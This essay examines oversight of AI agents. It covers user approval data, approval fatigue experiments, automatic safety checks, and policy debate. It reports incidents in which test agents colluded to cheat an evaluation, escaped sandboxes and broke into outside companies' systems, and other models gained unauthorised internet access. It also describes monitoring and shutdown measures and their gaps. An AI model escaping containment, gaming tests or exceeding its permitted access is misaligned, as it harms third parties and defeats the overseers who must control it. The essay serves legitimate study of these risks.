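Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with people ceding control, which users do willingly and can usually reverse. They also write that the balance of risk and benefit in a semi-autonomous agent depends partly on "the nature of human involvement", so they don't assume that a person who can approve an agent's actions is always a safeguard.

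OpenAI and Anthropic touch on a different danger, that of an agent exceeding the limits people have set. Anthropic's submission to NIST gives the example of an agent that worked out salaries it wasn't meant to see. In such cases the user hasn't agreed to what the agent did and may never find out about it.

Chan and colleagues' broadest concern is collective disempowerment, which could result from many sensible decisions to delegate, even with careful users and obedient agents.

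Better approval screens might help when people cede control to agents, and stronger barriers might help when agents exceed their limits. Neither measure would help a government decide when to stop automating its tax office.

### How much control users give up

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on ceding control. It covers millions of interactions with the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from software other companies had built on Claude, where the researchers could see only single tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. They sampled 998,481 of those calls.

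Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

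That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching closely, because an impatient user can interrupt as often as a vigilant one. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help.

The experienced users may also have been keener on the agent, and trusted it more, from the start. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

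The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic interprets these results as a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But "handle" refers to finishing tasks, and an agent can do damage while finishing a task. Mitchell and colleagues could reasonably call the same gap a safety margin.

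People were less involved in harder tasks. In software that other companies had built, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, looked irreversible. Claude classified the data, and when the researchers checked its work, they found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

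The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask, and counts this as a form of oversight. This oversight works only when the model recognises that it should ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

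Anthropic's two policy posts on agents mention neither Chan and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues, but a footnote in this study cites both papers, which suggests that Anthropic had read them. The footnote lists "the erosion of collective decision-making" among the risks that Chan and colleagues raised, though none of the study's measurements concerns that risk.

### What reviewers miss

People who have approved many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues found that few academics have studied approval prompts for agents. Independent evidence is therefore limited, and a developer paid for the clearest experiment.

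Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and did not know which part of their behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

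Fatigue may explain why the share of dangerous commands that reviewers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but it can't be the main reason they missed so many, because even fresh reviewers missed more than four in five. Perhaps they never read the requests closely, or didn't understand them.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. On this evidence, adding a person to the automatic check adds very little protection.

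Anthropic published the result to justify changing a product's default setting, and it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The testers also risked nothing of their own, and a programmer might read more carefully when a command could erase her employer's database.

Data from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which is stronger evidence. Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This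 comparison is uncertain because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

The catch rate matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of which are harmful and would cost $500 each. Reading and answering each approval request takes 20 cents' worth of the user's time, so reviewing all 1,000 costs $200.

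| Share of harmful actions caught | Expected harm prevented | Cost of reviewing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $800 | $200 | $600 |
| 20% | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| 5% | $50 | $200 | −$150 |

In general, approval is worth its cost only if

*c* > *k* / (*p* × *L*)

where *c* is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, *k* the cost of reviewing one action, *p* the probability that an action is harmful, and *L* the loss it would cause. With these numbers, the reviewer has to catch more than 20%, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't manage.

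If each harmful action would cost $50,000 instead, even the reviewer who catches 5% is worth having, because she prevents $5,000 of expected harm for $200. But the other $95,000 of expected harm remains. In high-stakes work, an approval step can therefore save more than it costs and still be a poor safeguard, and a company that relies on it may neglect better ones.

These findings suggest that ceding control does not always increase risk. A user who switches to auto mode gives up hundreds of decisions and may be safer as a result. But another AI system from the same company then makes those decisions, and this automatic check has its own failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with malicious examples and reported weaknesses. After Anthropic's repairs, the check missed 7% of the malicious examples, down from 12%. Anthropic advises users to personally review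 high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approving a plan

Developers also address approval fatigue by having the user approve the agent's whole plan before work starts, as in Claude Code's Plan Mode. Anthropic says the overall strategy tends to be where users most want to exercise judgment. Its later figures support this, with users rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions.

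A high rejection rate shows that people are reading the plans, but not that they are catching dangers, since a programmer may reject a plan simply because she prefers another design. The experiment with the testers used only single commands, so it doesn't show how many harmful plans they would have caught.

Some risks also arise only after the user has approved a plan. An agent may find a hidden instruction in a web page halfway through its work, or improvise when it runs into an obstacle. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an upload to a company drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The original plan could have been sensible. Auto mode blocked the action, which suggests that plan review works best alongside checks on what the agent does.

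Work is even harder to follow when an agent divides it among sub-agents. Anthropic conceded that users could no longer see such work as a single thread of actions, and it was still exploring how they could steer it.

### The July 2026 break-in

Approval screens do little to control an agent that leaves its intended environment. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of cybersecurity skills, AI models left theirs and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues worked. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

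Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the models obtained information that helped them score higher on the test. This resembles the reward hacking Chan and colleagues had warned about, except that the models went through another company's computers to get the information.

According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and quarantined.

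OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. One of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, another found related evidence on 27 June, and a security incident followed on 5 July. After the attack, OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, and announced it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. Booth describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

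OpenAI's 2023 white paper recommended automatic monitoring and a way to trace an agent to an accountable person. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company closely monitored agents on its internal coding platform but did not, by default, monitor the separate system it used for testing models. If that is right, OpenAI left a gap in its own precautions despite having described the risk well. The different teams' sightings also recall Nissenbaum's "many hands", although in this case one company was the developer, deployer and user.

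Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that within days there were growing calls from critics for OpenAI to disclose more about what had happened. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's own update at that point was seven bullet points long.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. Jackson and Ford credit the company for this but describe severe limits. The investigators had six days to study more than a thousand long transcripts. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they had no access to the unreleased model. They had to rely heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident, to read the material. Their findings are good evidence of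 the incident's scale but much weaker evidence of why the agents behaved as they did.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named the incident as one of two developments that showed growing risk. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

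By late September, OpenAI wanted developers to be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing such training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares this documentation with the evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries, but calls a full version for AI "aspirational".

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the changes on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to escape. Monitors follow everything its most capable research models do. If one of these models reaches the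 internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

OpenAI has built a central control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. If the control system becomes unavailable, the most capable research models stop too. This is close to the interruptibility that Shavit and colleagues recommended in 2023. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or another system gives the order. In the summer, OpenAI's main problem was that it didn't understand what it was seeing for weeks, and a faster shutdown would not have helped with that.

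Another incident, in September, partly tested the new arrangements. Monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Detection worked this time, unlike in the summer, but the barrier failed again. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach.

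### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company had found the cases in a review of its test records. In September it added a fourth case, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts.

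Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious. This search was much wider, but it also relied on the company's own model to judge its models' behaviour.

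In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed these cases on a failure of operational security and on two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that believes it is in a simulation may not know that it is harming anybody, so the cases could also look like simple errors by the people who set up the tests. Anthropic's 2025 framework had been vague about agents working against people's interests, but a year later the company had real examples.

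The same post mentions an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so it did not have to escape from a sealed environment. Many customers' agents also need the internet to do their jobs, so sealing them off is not an option.

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate it on more generous terms than OpenAI's investigators had. The investigation was to last an initial eight weeks, and Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information.

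Booth writes that in April Anthropic disclosed an earlier incident, in which an internal version of its Mythos model gained unauthorised access, and that the company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. Anthropic made the incident public, but someone who read only its post on trustworthy agents, published the same month, would not have learned that an agent exceeding its limits was already a practical concern.

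### The incidents and the case for a ban

In the July break-in, agents overrode limits that a leading developer had set, and people outside the company were harmed. This strongly supports Mitchell and colleagues' warning that agents free to write and run code could override human control.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence about the agents that people use every day, because they arose in tests of hacking skills with safeguards deliberately reduced. They do not show how often a coding assistant with its normal safeguards exceeds its limits when customers use it. But developers test their most capable models before anyone else can use them, so a new danger would probably appear first in such tests.

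The incidents also show a problem with the narrower of the paper's two definitions, under which a fully autonomous agent acts "beyond predefined constraints". Before the break-in, OpenAI could have said that its agents did not meet this definition because they were working within constraints. They met it only once they had broken out. A developer cannot comply with a ban based on this definition by checking the design in advance, because an agent becomes fully autonomous if its constraints fail.

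A supporter of a ban can point out that OpenAI had money, expertise and every reason to keep its models contained, and that another model reached the internet two months later. The anonymous employee told Booth that it's "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which campaigns for government to prepare for advanced AI, said society should prepare for a world in which even best practices aren't good enough.

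Those who favour containment can reply that these setups did not follow best practices. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who once audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was not fully sealed off. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI missed several warnings, and Anthropic's partner connected a test to the internet by mistake. Better engineering could fix much of this without anyone giving up code-writing agents.

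The incidents are compatible with both views. Choosing between them requires knowing how often well-built containment fails, how bad the failures are, and what people would lose without these agents. Five or six incidents, mostly in poorly sealed environments, can't establish that. But they are a strong reason not to test such agents under the old precautions.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson from the one in his researchers' paper. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and called for open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face's business is distributing AI openly, so one would expect him to want this anyway. He is not an author of the paper, and his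 statement doesn't settle whether a ban would be wise.

### Control by society

None of this evidence directly measures collective disempowerment. A programmer who stops approving individual commands has not taken any power away from the public, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.

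The change to auto mode is a little closer to what Chan and colleagues feared. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans used auto mode unless the customer or an administrator had already chosen another setting. Customers can switch back, though they may well be safer if they stay in auto mode. But many people handed over the same decisions at once because one company changed a default, and few will have thought carefully about it.

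A society can only decide what to do about events like the July break-in if it learns of them, and OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this one. Booth explains that recent laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have covered the break-in, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

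OpenAI disclosed the incident, but it also chose the investigators and decided what they could see. Under its November rules, employees can flag incidents for possible publication, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. EconoTimes reported in November that California was suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from testing environments, and that the state wanted a judge to order safeguards.
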